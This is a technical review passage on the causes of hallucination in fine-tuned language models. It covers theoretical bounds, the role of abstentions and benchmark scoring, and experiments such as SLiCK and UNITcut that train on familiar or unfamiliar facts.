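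Teaching a model when to abstain is hard because, as Goldberg points out, a trainer who doesn't know what the model knows can only teach crude rules, such as never answering questions about people. If 5% of the training answers say "I don't know", and they are assigned to questions without regard to the model's knowledge, the model learns to say it 5% of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the citation example. Abstentions are useful only if they fall on questions that this particular model can't answer and the model can detect what those questions have in common.

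According to The Decoder, Schulman thought that models could judge fairly well whether they know the answer to a simple question. He proposed training them on examples of abstaining, then using reinforcement learning to teach them when to abstain. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for an abstention and a strongly negative one for an error, but warns that the balance is hard to get right. The examples have to come first because a model that never abstains can't earn a score for abstaining. Training can also make a model abstain too often.

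This explanation is easy to confuse with imitation beyond knowledge because a good abstention both removes an unfamiliar answer and adds an admission of ignorance. A cleaner test would train a model only on facts it knows, without any abstentions. That model should still guess on new questions if missing abstentions cause the guessing, but guess less if unfamiliar claims cause it. Becker and colleagues' methods for rewriting answers can't fully separate the two explanations, because the rewriting model may substitute a refusal when too little of an answer survives. The missing-abstentions explanation would be wrong if training on well-placed abstentions didn't change how often the model guesses on new questions, or if it made the model decline familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often.

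### Factual forgetting

The explanations so far concern facts the model never learned. Kaplan and colleagues compare three possible mechanisms by which models lose facts they had learned.

The first explanation is behavioural. Training rewards an answer to every question, so the model may drift towards answers that have no basis in what it learned earlier. The damage should then be similar whatever the new facts look like. The second is limited capacity, where new facts compete with old ones for space. The damage should then be spread widely and grow with the number of new facts. The third is interference, where a new fact disturbs old ones that have a similar internal representation. An invented city with a plausible name should then harm knowledge of real cities, while a random code in place of the name should harm almost nothing. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with invented names favour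 interference.

This result has limited bearing on Schulman's argument, because the experiments tested questions that the base model had answered reliably before fine-tuning. Schulman and Goldberg were mainly worried about questions it could not answer. A model could learn to invent spin-off films when it doesn't know of any, and still answer correctly when asked for the capital of France. The experiments are evidence against behavioural drift as the main cause of forgetting, but they leave open whether imitation causes guessing.

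If the model hallucinates because fine-tuning made it forget facts, its accuracy should fall on questions it used to get right, and fall more when the training data contain more new facts. If those answers stay correct while false statements become more common elsewhere, forgetting isn't the reason. LIMA's small number of examples doesn't rule out forgetting, since a thousand long answers can contain many thousands of claims.

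A model can also give a wrong answer without having forgotten the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in which the model has the facts but fails to use them. In one example, a user who lives 50 metres from a car wash asks whether to walk or drive there. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, even though the user needs the car there to wash it. A larger test used 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists and ended with a fact that excluded one of them. When given only the candidates' names, eight configurations of commercial models had error rates from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of the errors occurred even though the model answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact alone.

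Hu and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which the association seen more often in pretraining determines the answer. They have to assume that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates, a strong assumption that they discuss at some length. Their experiments did not compare models before and after SFT, but they do give a good reason to use identical wording in such a comparison, since a harder question might produce an error without any loss of knowledge.

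### Inheritance from pretraining

The citation example used 1,000 fine-tuning answers, but a base model faces a similar problem on a much larger scale. It learns that obituaries give dates of birth and how people write those dates, but it can't work out the date for someone whose obituary it never read. Kalai and Vempala use the example of a sentence about a woman called Alexa Wilkins who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Considering "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful when a phone suggests the next word, but using the same probabilities to write whole sentences will produce many about meals that never happened.

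Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalise the argument by comparing writing with a true-or-false test. Half the statements in the test are valid and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take the test by accepting statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. If err is the share of errors in what the model generates and err_iiv its error rate on the test, then

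$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

where |𝒱| and |ℰ| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which is explained below. Spelling follows patterns, so the test is easy and the bound is close to zero. With birthdays that are absent from the training data, no method beats a coin toss. The test error is then near one half and the generation error near one. This fits the common observation that models misdate people in perfectly spelled sentences.

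### The bound from facts seen once

To put a number on missing facts, both papers use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that was never in the data. Kalai and colleagues call this share, *s*, the singleton rate. With *N* training examples, and with at least 99% probability,

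$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}$$

Here *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, which is 364 if all the questions are about birthdays. In that case, with 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the last two terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the model must give a false answer at least 18% of the time. The paper also shows that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum. The facts that appear once serve only to estimate how many facts the model never saw. The errors come from those unseen facts, even if the model has memorised every fact that appeared once.

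The theorem relies on strong assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, with one way of writing it.
- The training data contain no errors, though they may contain abstentions.
- New questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.
- The model is close to calibrated, so δ is small.

The original version by Kalai and Vempala had no prompts or abstentions and allowed at most one such fact per document. It also required that no unseen fact be far more likely than the rest.

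Errors in the data or unusual questions would probably lead the model to make more errors, so the idealised assumptions about them are not a serious weakness. The theorem depends most on the assumption of calibration. In it, δ is the difference between the share of the model's own answers and the share of the training answers to which the model gives a probability above a fixed threshold. Suppose the training texts give a date for nine birthday questions in ten and "I don't know" for the tenth. A calibrated model has to name dates at roughly that rate, even for people it has never read about. If it always declined to answer in those cases, it would make no errors, but it would no longer match its data.

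Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, the model still has room to improve. Later training can worsen calibration, as it did for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that all language models must hallucinate. A program that looks up answers in a table and outputs "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate.

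In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues add that putting abstentions into the pretraining text would not remove most of the errors. This does not contradict the missing-abstentions explanation, which concerns fine-tuning data. People who write "I don't know" on the internet are reporting their own ignorance, whereas the abstentions in a fine-tuning set can be chosen to match what a particular model has failed to learn.

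The theorem also does not apply directly to a dataset like LIMA. With *N* = 1,000, the term that depends on *N* is about 2.4, so the bound falls below zero. The theory also only partly explains invented references. Kalai and Vempala note that even papers nobody cites appear on their authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes, so there is no statistical reason why a model must invent titles. They suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. AliceD's answer required a link between a particular claim and the paper that supports it, which is probably rarer than the title itself.

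The most direct test of inheritance is to compare the base model with its fine-tuned version on the same questions. A few examples in the prompt can get the base model to answer in the right format. If it makes as many false statements as the fine-tuned model, the errors were there already. If it makes clearly fewer, fine-tuning added some. The decline in ChatGPT's FActScore for obscure people fits inheritance, but any explanation that involves unknown facts predicts the same decline.

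### When a guess beats an abstention

Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

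Now let a wrong answer cost *L* points. Guessing is worthwhile only if

$$p-(1-p)L>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 therefore calls for more than 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 for more than 75% and a penalty of 9 for more than 90%. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, which is a slip that the *Nature* paper corrects.)

Two hypothetical models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The cautious model declines to answer the other 40, while the guessing model attempts them and gets 4 right.

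| Penalty for an error | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 60 | −44 |

Any penalty above one ninth of a point would put the cautious model ahead. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, nine of which score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with some invented content.

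Kalai and colleagues give examples from real models in their *Nature* paper. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, though it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. The researchers also tried a simple remedy on four leading models, in which each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four but also reduced correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

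This explains why developers might keep a model that guesses, but not why the model guesses in the first place. In its summary, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument also applies less well to LIMA than to commercial systems, because LIMA's team chose among versions of the model by hand. The team may have preferred full answers to ones that admitted gaps, but it was not trying to raise an accuracy score. If scoring is the main reason that models guess, a model like LIMA should guess less than a commercial one with the same knowledge.

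### Which explanations can hold together

Several of these causes could contribute to the same invented reference. Pretraining leaves the model without a suitable source, but the style of the training answers requires one. Training on unfamiliar citations teaches the model to invent a source, and no example shows it how to answer without one. Factual forgetting can happen in the same model but produces different errors. The explanations conflict only if one is claimed to be enough on its own. The table shows what each explanation predicts under that claim for three changes to the training data.

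| Explanation | Replace unfamiliar details with familiar ones in the same style | Shorten answers and remove citations, with the same share of unfamiliar details | Add abstentions where the base model lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation beyond knowledge | Less guessing | Little change per claim | Less guessing |
| Style imitation | No change | Fewer false claims per answer | More abstention on all questions, known or not |
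| Missing abstentions | Little change | Little change | Less guessing |
| Factual forgetting | Fewer errors on facts once known | Improvement only if fewer new facts remain | Improvement only if abstentions replace new facts |
| Inheritance | Errors stay at the base model's level | Same error rate per claim | Less guessing, but lower scores for accuracy |

The last column is the least useful for distinguishing the explanations. Several of them predict that well-placed abstentions will help, so success there would benefit users but be weak evidence about the cause.

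The superficial alignment hypothesis fits some of these explanations better than others. If fine-tuning only selects a format, we would expect style imitation. We would also expect inheritance, since the gaps in knowledge date from pretraining. The hypothesis fits missing abstentions too, because the internet contains many people admitting that they don't know, and a few examples should be enough to bring out that behaviour, much as six examples improved LIMA's formatting. But selecting a format would not teach the model which questions to decline.

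Forgetting is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues claim that models acquire their knowledge in pretraining, which doesn't rule out losing some of it later. But if fine-tuning on a thousand examples erased many facts, it would be odd to describe fine-tuning as a choice of format.

Whether the superficial alignment hypothesis is compatible with imitation beyond knowledge depends on what counts as a format. If a format includes only visible features such as length, headings and brackets, the hypothesis predicts that it shouldn't matter whether the model knows the facts in its training answers, which contradicts Schulman and Goldberg. If a format can also include answering confidently without recalling the fact, the hypothesis is compatible with their argument, but it no longer predicts whether familiar facts are safer to train on, which is the practical question for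 anyone assembling a thousand examples.

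## Experiments that teach models unknown facts in question-and-answer form

Short factual questions are the simplest way to test whether familiar facts are safer to train on. Each question has one answer, a program can check it, and researchers can ask the base model the same question before fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested Schulman's argument by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions such as where a person was born or who founded a company. The models in this and other experiments from 2024 are now old, and researchers have repeated only some of the results on newer ones.

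### Sorting questions with SLiCK

Gekhman and colleagues devised a method called SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) to find out which facts were new to the model. The base model answers each question ten times greedily, always picking the most probable next token, and 160 times with some randomness. The answers come from ten prompts, each with a different set of four solved examples, because the choice of examples can change the answer.

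| Category | Greedy answers | Random answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
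| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The categories are estimates. If the model has a 1% chance of answering correctly on each sample, it will miss on all 160 in about one case out of five, and the question may count as Unknown. Lucky guesses cause the opposite error, making a question count as known when the model doesn't know the answer. Only 5% of the questions about which country a place is in count as Unknown, compared with 53% of those about where a person was born, probably in part because there are few countries to choose from. The Unknown category seems sound, since none of the models that Gekhman and colleagues tested by category answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly after fine-tuning.

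### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with the same mix of question types, and varied the share of Unknown questions. The rest came from the three Known categories. No subject or answer from the test appeared in the training sets, so the model had to answer test questions from what it had learned in pretraining. They trained the model for 50 epochs, by which time it had memorised every training answer.

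The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the Known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the Known answers but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Ending training at this peak is called early stopping. With further training, the model learned the remaining Unknown answers and its accuracy fell. A higher share of Unknown questions lowered accuracy at every stage, by up to 14 percentage points. The pattern also held at learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower.

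A set with more Unknown questions has fewer Known ones, so the drop in accuracy could come from a shortage of useful examples. To check, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown questions from each set and trained on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, the models trained without Unknown questions were clearly more accurate, and their lead grew with the number of questions deleted. They also lost very little accuracy between the early peak and the 50th epoch, so long training alone did little harm.

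### The regression

After each epoch, Gekhman and colleagues counted how many Known and Unknown training answers the model had learned. They then fitted a linear equation to the test accuracy, in per cent:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{kn}}\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} + \beta_{\text{unk}}\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here *N*_kn and *N*_unk are the two counts and |*D*| is the size of the training set. The coefficients were β₀ = 36.9, β_kn = 7.3 and β_unk = −8.3, and the equation accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy. For every 100 Unknown answers the model learned, accuracy was therefore lower by 100/6,142 × 8.3 ≈ 0.14 points, or about 14 of the 10,481 test questions. For every 100 Known answers it learned, accuracy was higher by about 12 questions.

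Take the training set in which half the questions are Unknown, and suppose that at an early epoch the model has learned 90% of the Known answers and 10% of the Unknown ones. (These percentages are only for illustration.) The equation gives

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.45 - 8.3 \times 0.05 \approx 39.8$$

and, once the model has learned everything,

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0.5 = 36.4$$

The equation predicts a loss of 3.4 points. Measured accuracy fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs, so the equation gets the size of the loss roughly right but puts both accuracy levels too low. It does worse when all the questions are Unknown, predicting 28.6% when measured accuracy was 25.8%. Going from half Unknown to all Unknown lowered accuracy by 13 points instead of the predicted 7.8. The relationship is only roughly linear, and accuracy seems to fall faster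 once few Known examples remain.

The harm also spread to question types absent from the training data. On seven such types, the coefficients were 3.2 for Known answers and −3.0 for Unknown ones, and the largest drop was 6 points. So training on the locations of obscure places could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

### Forgetting and guessing in the results

Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one category at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the whole test, after early stopping and after 50 epochs, and on two of the test's categories after 50 epochs.

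| Training questions | Whole test, early stopping | Whole test, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 |

With early stopping, the model trained on Unknown questions still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly. By the 50th epoch, it answered about 980 fewer HighlyKnown questions and about 440 fewer MaybeKnown questions correctly, and only about 200 more in the other two categories.

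Gekhman and colleagues call this factual forgetting hallucination with respect to pre-existing knowledge. They don't separate facts the model has lost from facts it still stores but no longer produces. Because the harm reached unrelated types of question, they suggest that the model had learned to answer without drawing on what it knew. This explanation is close to Schulman's argument, but interference between facts would also lower accuracy.

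The experiment provides much weaker evidence about guessing. The solved examples in the prompt led the base model to answer everything, so it already gave wrong answers to Unknown questions, as the fine-tuned model did. Fine-tuning could therefore hardly increase guessing, and accuracy would not have shown an increase anyway. Gekhman and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an experiment by Kang and colleagues from the same year. When those fine-tuned models faced questions they couldn't answer, their responses resembled the training answers to unfamiliar questions.

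### Why MaybeKnown examples helped

The model trained on MaybeKnown questions did better overall than the one trained on HighlyKnown questions, which cover the facts the model knows best. Its advantage came mostly from the MaybeKnown test questions, and it did almost as well as the other model on the HighlyKnown test questions. Practice with facts that the model recalls unreliably may improve its recall of similar facts.

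Gekhman and colleagues cite this result as evidence against a strict version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The two training sets had the same format, so if fine-tuning taught only format, they should have produced equally good models. The argument is good, but it shows only that fine-tuning affects how well a model uses its knowledge. The slow learning of Unknown answers supports the other half of the hypothesis, that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining.

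Training on MaybeKnown questions can still do harm, however. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained two newer models only on MaybeKnown questions from another dataset, then sorted all the questions again. About 21% of the questions that had been HighlyKnown for Qwen2-7B fell into a lower category, as did 14% of those for LLaMA3-8B. Some questions change category by chance when the same model is tested twice, but Li and colleagues repeated the test without fine-tuning and attribute much of the change to training. Their criterion is also stricter than accuracy, since one wrong greedy answer in ten is enough to remove a question from HighlyKnown. Some Unknown questions also rose to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown (3% for Qwen2-7B and 8% for LLaMA3-8B), although none of them were in the training data.

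### Training on popular and obscure facts

A fact can be hard for a model to use even if it appeared in pretraining. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) showed this first with a small model and artificial facts. The model saw every fact in pretraining, some far more often than others. Fine-tuning on the most frequent facts gave about 10% better accuracy on new questions than fine-tuning on the rarest, even when the model could recall all the facts in their original wording. The difference shrank with longer pretraining.

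Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a simplified one-layer model. When asked for a person's occupation, the model can draw on the name or on the word "occupation", which by itself suggests a common answer such as "actor". How much the model uses each depends on its attention, the weight it gives to each part of the prompt. Let *w* be the attention on the name and 1 − *w* the attention on the question word. Let *S* be how strongly the name points to the correct answer, and *d* how much the question word favours "actor" over that answer. If the name gives no support to "actor", the model answers wrongly when

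$$wS \le (1-w)d, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w \le \frac{d}{S+d}$$

With *d* = 1, a model must give the name just over 25% of its attention to answer correctly about a well-known person with *S* = 3, and over 67% for an obscure person with *S* = 0.5. A model that gives names 40% of its attention gets the well-known person right and the obscure one wrong, although it has stored something about both.

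Fine-tuning on facts about an obscure person tends to lower *w*, because the name does little to reduce the loss and the question word does more. Fine-tuning on famous people has the opposite effect. Either change affects every question of the same type. So true answers about obscure people could teach a model to call other people actors, even when it has their real occupations stored.

To test this on Llama 7B, Ghosal and colleagues made two training sets with the same three answers: USA, soccer and actor. One set asked about popular subjects, such as the actor Vanessa Angel, and the other about obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. None of the test questions had these answers. Training on obscure subjects raised accuracy from 20.1% to 37.4%, and training on popular ones raised it to 44.5%. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions but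 differed on less popular ones. The model trained on popular subjects also gave more attention to the subject's name, as the theory predicts, though this doesn't prove that attention caused the difference in accuracy.

The advice to train on popular facts may only appear to conflict with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that HighlyKnown questions were not the best training data. In most of their other tests, Ghosal and colleagues trained on the more popular half of a dataset, which probably included many facts that the model recalled only some of the time.

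### A small model trained on a larger model's answers

Schulman expected small models to hallucinate more if they learned from ChatGPT's answers. In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) tested a version of this prediction with LLaMA 7B and 13B, two smaller relatives of LIMA's base model. Each model answered trivia questions, and the researchers kept its correct answers and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the 7B model on either its own set of answers or the 13B model's set. The 13B model's set was more likely to contain correct answers that the 7B model didn't know.

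On 17,524 new questions, the model trained on the 13B answers made more errors after every epoch than the model trained on its own answers, with an average increase of 125% over five epochs. After the fifth epoch, it gave 1,134 wrong answers, compared with 426 for the other model. Wee and Baghdadi conclude that this confirms the hypothesis.

That conclusion is too strong. The 13B model could answer more questions correctly, so its set contained fewer examples of "I don't know", and the 7B model may have answered more often for that reason alone. Over the five epochs combined, training on the 13B set produced 3,937 more wrong answers and 3,935 more correct ones, so the additional answers were right about half the time. A user who minds errors much more than abstentions would still prefer the cautious model. Isolating the effect of unfamiliar answers would require two sets with equal numbers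 of abstentions.

This experiment comes closer to measuring guessing than Gekhman and colleagues' does, because the model could decline to answer. But the published counts don't separate questions the 7B model could answer before fine-tuning from those it couldn't, so some of the errors may come from forgetting.

### Results that later studies reproduced

Later work gives the most support to the finding that learning unknown facts harms knowledge of old ones. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced this in three newer models, with losses of about 11 to 15 points. In their experiments too, accuracy first rose and then fell as the model learned the unknown answers.

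Becker and colleagues extended the test to long answers by fine-tuning Qwen 3 4B on answers in which the base model could recall all, half or none of the factual claims. When the resulting models wrote biographies, Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the claims from the model trained on all familiar facts, 39.5% from the one trained on half, and 39.1% from the one trained on none. This reproduces the benefit of training only on familiar facts, but not the linear relationship, since training on half familiar facts was hardly better than training on none.

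Neither team tested the advantage of MaybeKnown examples. Kaplan and colleagues left MaybeKnown questions out of their training data, and Becker and colleagues divided claims only into known and unknown.

### Whether LIMA stopped early enough

LIMA's team chose among versions of the model from the 5th to the 10th epoch, the same range in which Gekhman and colleagues' models reached their best accuracy. LIMA may have stopped before it learned many unfamiliar details, but this is an inference, because the two studies used different models, data and learning-rate schedules.

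Epochs are a poor unit for the comparison because the number of updates in each one depends on the dataset and batch size. With 6,142 questions in batches of 128, Gekhman and colleagues' models reached their peak after roughly 240 to 480 updates to the weights. LIMA's 1,000 examples in batches of 32 give about 160 updates by the 5th epoch and 310 by the 10th. Both runs started with a learning rate of 0.00001, but LIMA's fell during training while Gekhman and colleagues' stayed fixed. Measured in updates, LIMA also stopped at about the right time or slightly before.

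But each of LIMA's updates covered far more text. A batch contained about 24,000 tokens of prompts and long answers, while a batch of short questions contained only a few answer tokens per question. LIMA's base model was also large and may have needed fewer passes to memorise a detail. LIMA's rising perplexity suggests that some memorisation had begun. Harm appeared sooner in later experiments. Kaplan and colleagues saw accuracy decline after one or two epochs, with a higher learning rate and about 1,000 updates per epoch. Wu and colleagues found harm at three epochs on instruction data.

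Early stopping may not remove the harm completely. Ghosal and colleagues tuned the stopping point and learning rate separately for each dataset, but on history questions from MMLU, Llama 7B still scored 61.4% after training on the more familiar half of the questions and 58.8% after training on all of them. The drop suggests that adding the less familiar half did harm. Gekhman and colleagues add that early stopping may work less well when a dataset covers many tasks, each with its own best stopping point. LIMA's data mixes stories, advice and technical answers, and its team chose a stopping point without measuring factual accuracy.

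A researcher could settle the matter by repeating LIMA's training and testing the model after each epoch, both on details from the training answers, such as the serial number of the Millennium Falcon, and on facts the base model could already recall. If the model learned the details only after the 10th epoch, early stopping would have prevented most of the effect that Gekhman and colleagues found.

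### Short answers and invented citations

Isolated questions work well for measuring forgetting. Researchers can sort facts by how reliably the model recalls them, change the training mixture while keeping the format fixed, and compare the model's answers to the same questions before and after training. They can also be fairly sure which training answers were new to the model, which is much harder with a long answer containing dozens of claims.

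The quiz results can't show whether training on unfamiliar facts makes a model more likely to volunteer a reference. A quiz question requires the model to name a place or a person, but it can usually answer other questions well without naming a source. A fine-tuned model could keep all its old knowledge and score as well as before on every quiz, yet include an invented author and year in half its other answers.

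Citations are also harder to mark. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions with more than one correct answer and accepted only exact matches. Many papers could support the claim that glial cells migrate, so a model that cites a different one from "(Klämbt, 2009)" hasn't necessarily made an error, and someone has to look the reference up. For the same reason, it is hard to use SLiCK to establish whether the citation was unfamiliar to LLaMA 65B. If the base model were asked for a source 170 times and never named Klämbt, it might just have been more likely to name other papers.

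## Experiments that remove unfamiliar claims from instruction data

Most answers in a dataset like LIMA mix claims that the base model learned in pretraining with claims that it didn't. A long answer about brain cells may contain thirty of the first kind and two of the second. To test Schulman's argument on such data, researchers estimate which claims the base model knows, delete the others, and compare a model trained on the edited answers with one trained on the originals. Wu and colleagues did this to LIMA and another dataset with a method they call UNITcut.

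### Claim-conditioned probability

UNITcut relies on a score called claim-conditioned probability (CCP). *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) introduced CCP to find errors in a model's own text. The probability that the model gives to the words of a claim would be a simpler score, but it can be low because the model is unsure what kind of fact comes next (a person's field of study or the year they graduated), how to word it ("painting" or "art"), or what the fact is. Only uncertainty about the fact itself suggests an error.

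To isolate it, the software takes the most probable alternatives to each word and puts them into the sentence one at a time. A second model then judges whether the new text entails the original, contradicts it or does neither. If *x*_j is the word, *x*_{<j} the text before it and *x*_j^k the *k*-th alternative (the word itself is one of them), then

$$\text{CCP}(x_j)=\frac{\sum_{k:\ \text{entails}}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k:\ \text{entails or contradicts}}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}$$

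Function words such as "the" get a CCP of 1. The uncertainty of a whole claim *C* is

$$U(C)=1-\prod_{j\in C}\text{CCP}(x_j)$$

The claim "She studied painting in Vienna" can serve as an example, with invented probabilities. After "She studied", the model gives 0.30 to "painting" and 0.10 to "art", which the second model accepts as the same claim. It gives 0.15 to "sculpture" and 0.05 to "law", which contradict the claim, and 0.40 to words such as "under", which would begin a different kind of claim. The CCP of "painting" is therefore 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. For the city, the model gives 0.45 to "Vienna", 0.45 to other cities and 0.10 to unrelated words, so the CCP is 0.45/0.90 = 0.50. If the model gives the remaining words a probability of 1, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.67 × 0.50, or about 0.67. Using the plain probabilities of the two words instead would give 1 − 0.30 × 0.45, or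 about 0.87, which overstates how unfamiliar the claim is.

Wu and colleagues apply CCP to text that people wrote, which was a new use for the score. The score depends on everything earlier in the answer, so if an answer gives the date of a bridge twice, the second mention will look familiar even if the base model never learned the date. CCP also can't check tables, and one LIMA answer lists the populations of ten German cities in a table. Because the score measures nothing useful in fiction, Wu and colleagues apply it only to answers to information-seeking questions, which make up 171 of the 1,022 examples in their copy of LIMA.

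### Cutting the most uncertain quarter

With the scores in hand, UNITcut works as follows:

1. A language model splits each training answer into atomic claims.
2. The software calculates each claim's uncertainty from the probabilities of the base model that is about to be fine-tuned.
3. The quarter of claims with the highest uncertainty count as unfamiliar.
4. GPT-4o writes a new answer from the remaining claims, in their original order and without adding any. If no claims remain, the new answer is an apology. If none were unfamiliar, the original answer stays.
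5. The base model trains on the new answers for three epochs.

Wu and colleagues chose a quarter for simplicity. Because the cutoff is relative, filtering would remove a quarter of the claims whether the base model knew every fact in the dataset or none of them.

Their second dataset, LFRQA, has 14,016 human-written answers in seven subject areas, including biomedicine and finance. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 10%, 40%, 70% and 100% of it, each time with and without LIMA. The models then wrote 500 biographies and 500 descriptions of entities from WildHalu, a benchmark in which many entities have no Wikipedia page. Truthfulness is the percentage of claims that an automatic fact-checker confirmed. For informativeness, GPT-4o was told to ignore correctness and compare each answer with one from a model trained on LIMA. A model's informativeness score is its percentage of wins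 plus half its percentage of ties.

UNITcut raised truthfulness in all 32 comparisons. The table gives the average change in points over the eight data mixtures.

| Base model | Truthfulness, biographies | Truthfulness, WildHalu | Informativeness, biographies | Informativeness, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +14.6 | +9.9 | −10.1 | −10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +8.0 | +2.8 | −1.2 | +4.1 |

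Llama became less informative in every comparison, while Qwen became more informative in 11 of 16. Wu and colleagues suggest that the same data contains more unfamiliar claims for a weaker model and therefore harms it more. The two models also differ in family and pretraining data, so size may not explain the different results.

The results for Llama on LFRQA alone are the most persuasive. With the original answers, going from 10% to 100% of the dataset lowered the truthfulness of biographies from 56.5% to 50.2%. With the edited answers, the same increase raised it from 59.7% to 70.5%. Because the increase was the same in both cases, the number of examples can't explain the opposite results. But the edited answers were also shorter, and some were apologies. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the models abstained, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from declining to answer.

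### The measured effect of adding LIMA

Because Wu and colleagues trained each model with and without LIMA, their results also show what LIMA does to truthfulness. Adding it to the original LFRQA answers lowered truthfulness in all 16 comparisons, by the following number of points:

| Base model and test | 10% of LFRQA | 40% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biographies | −5.6 | −5.9 | −4.8 | −3.3 |
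| Llama-3.1-8B, WildHalu | −2.8 | −5.1 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, biographies | −7.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, WildHalu | −4.7 | −4.4 | −7.4 | −0.8 |

The comparisons are not independent, since the LFRQA subsets overlap and every comparison uses the same LIMA data, but such consistent results would be surprising if they were due to chance. Wu and colleagues plotted the effect of adding LIMA separately in the first version of their paper. In the second version, from May 2025, readers have to work it out from the main table. The caption of the significance test table in that version still mentions adding LIMA, but the table covers only the removal of unfamiliar claims.

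LIMA's unfamiliar claims may not have caused the drop in truthfulness, because LIMA also differs from LFRQA in answer length and type of task. Its answers are on average five and a half times as long as LFRQA's and contain five times as many claims, and it includes stories, code and advice. Even when all of LFRQA is in the mixture, LIMA supplies 7% of the examples but more than a quarter of the answer text. A model that learned only to write longer answers from LIMA would probably become less truthful too, and GPT-4o did rate Llama's answers as more informative in all eight comparisons once LIMA was included.

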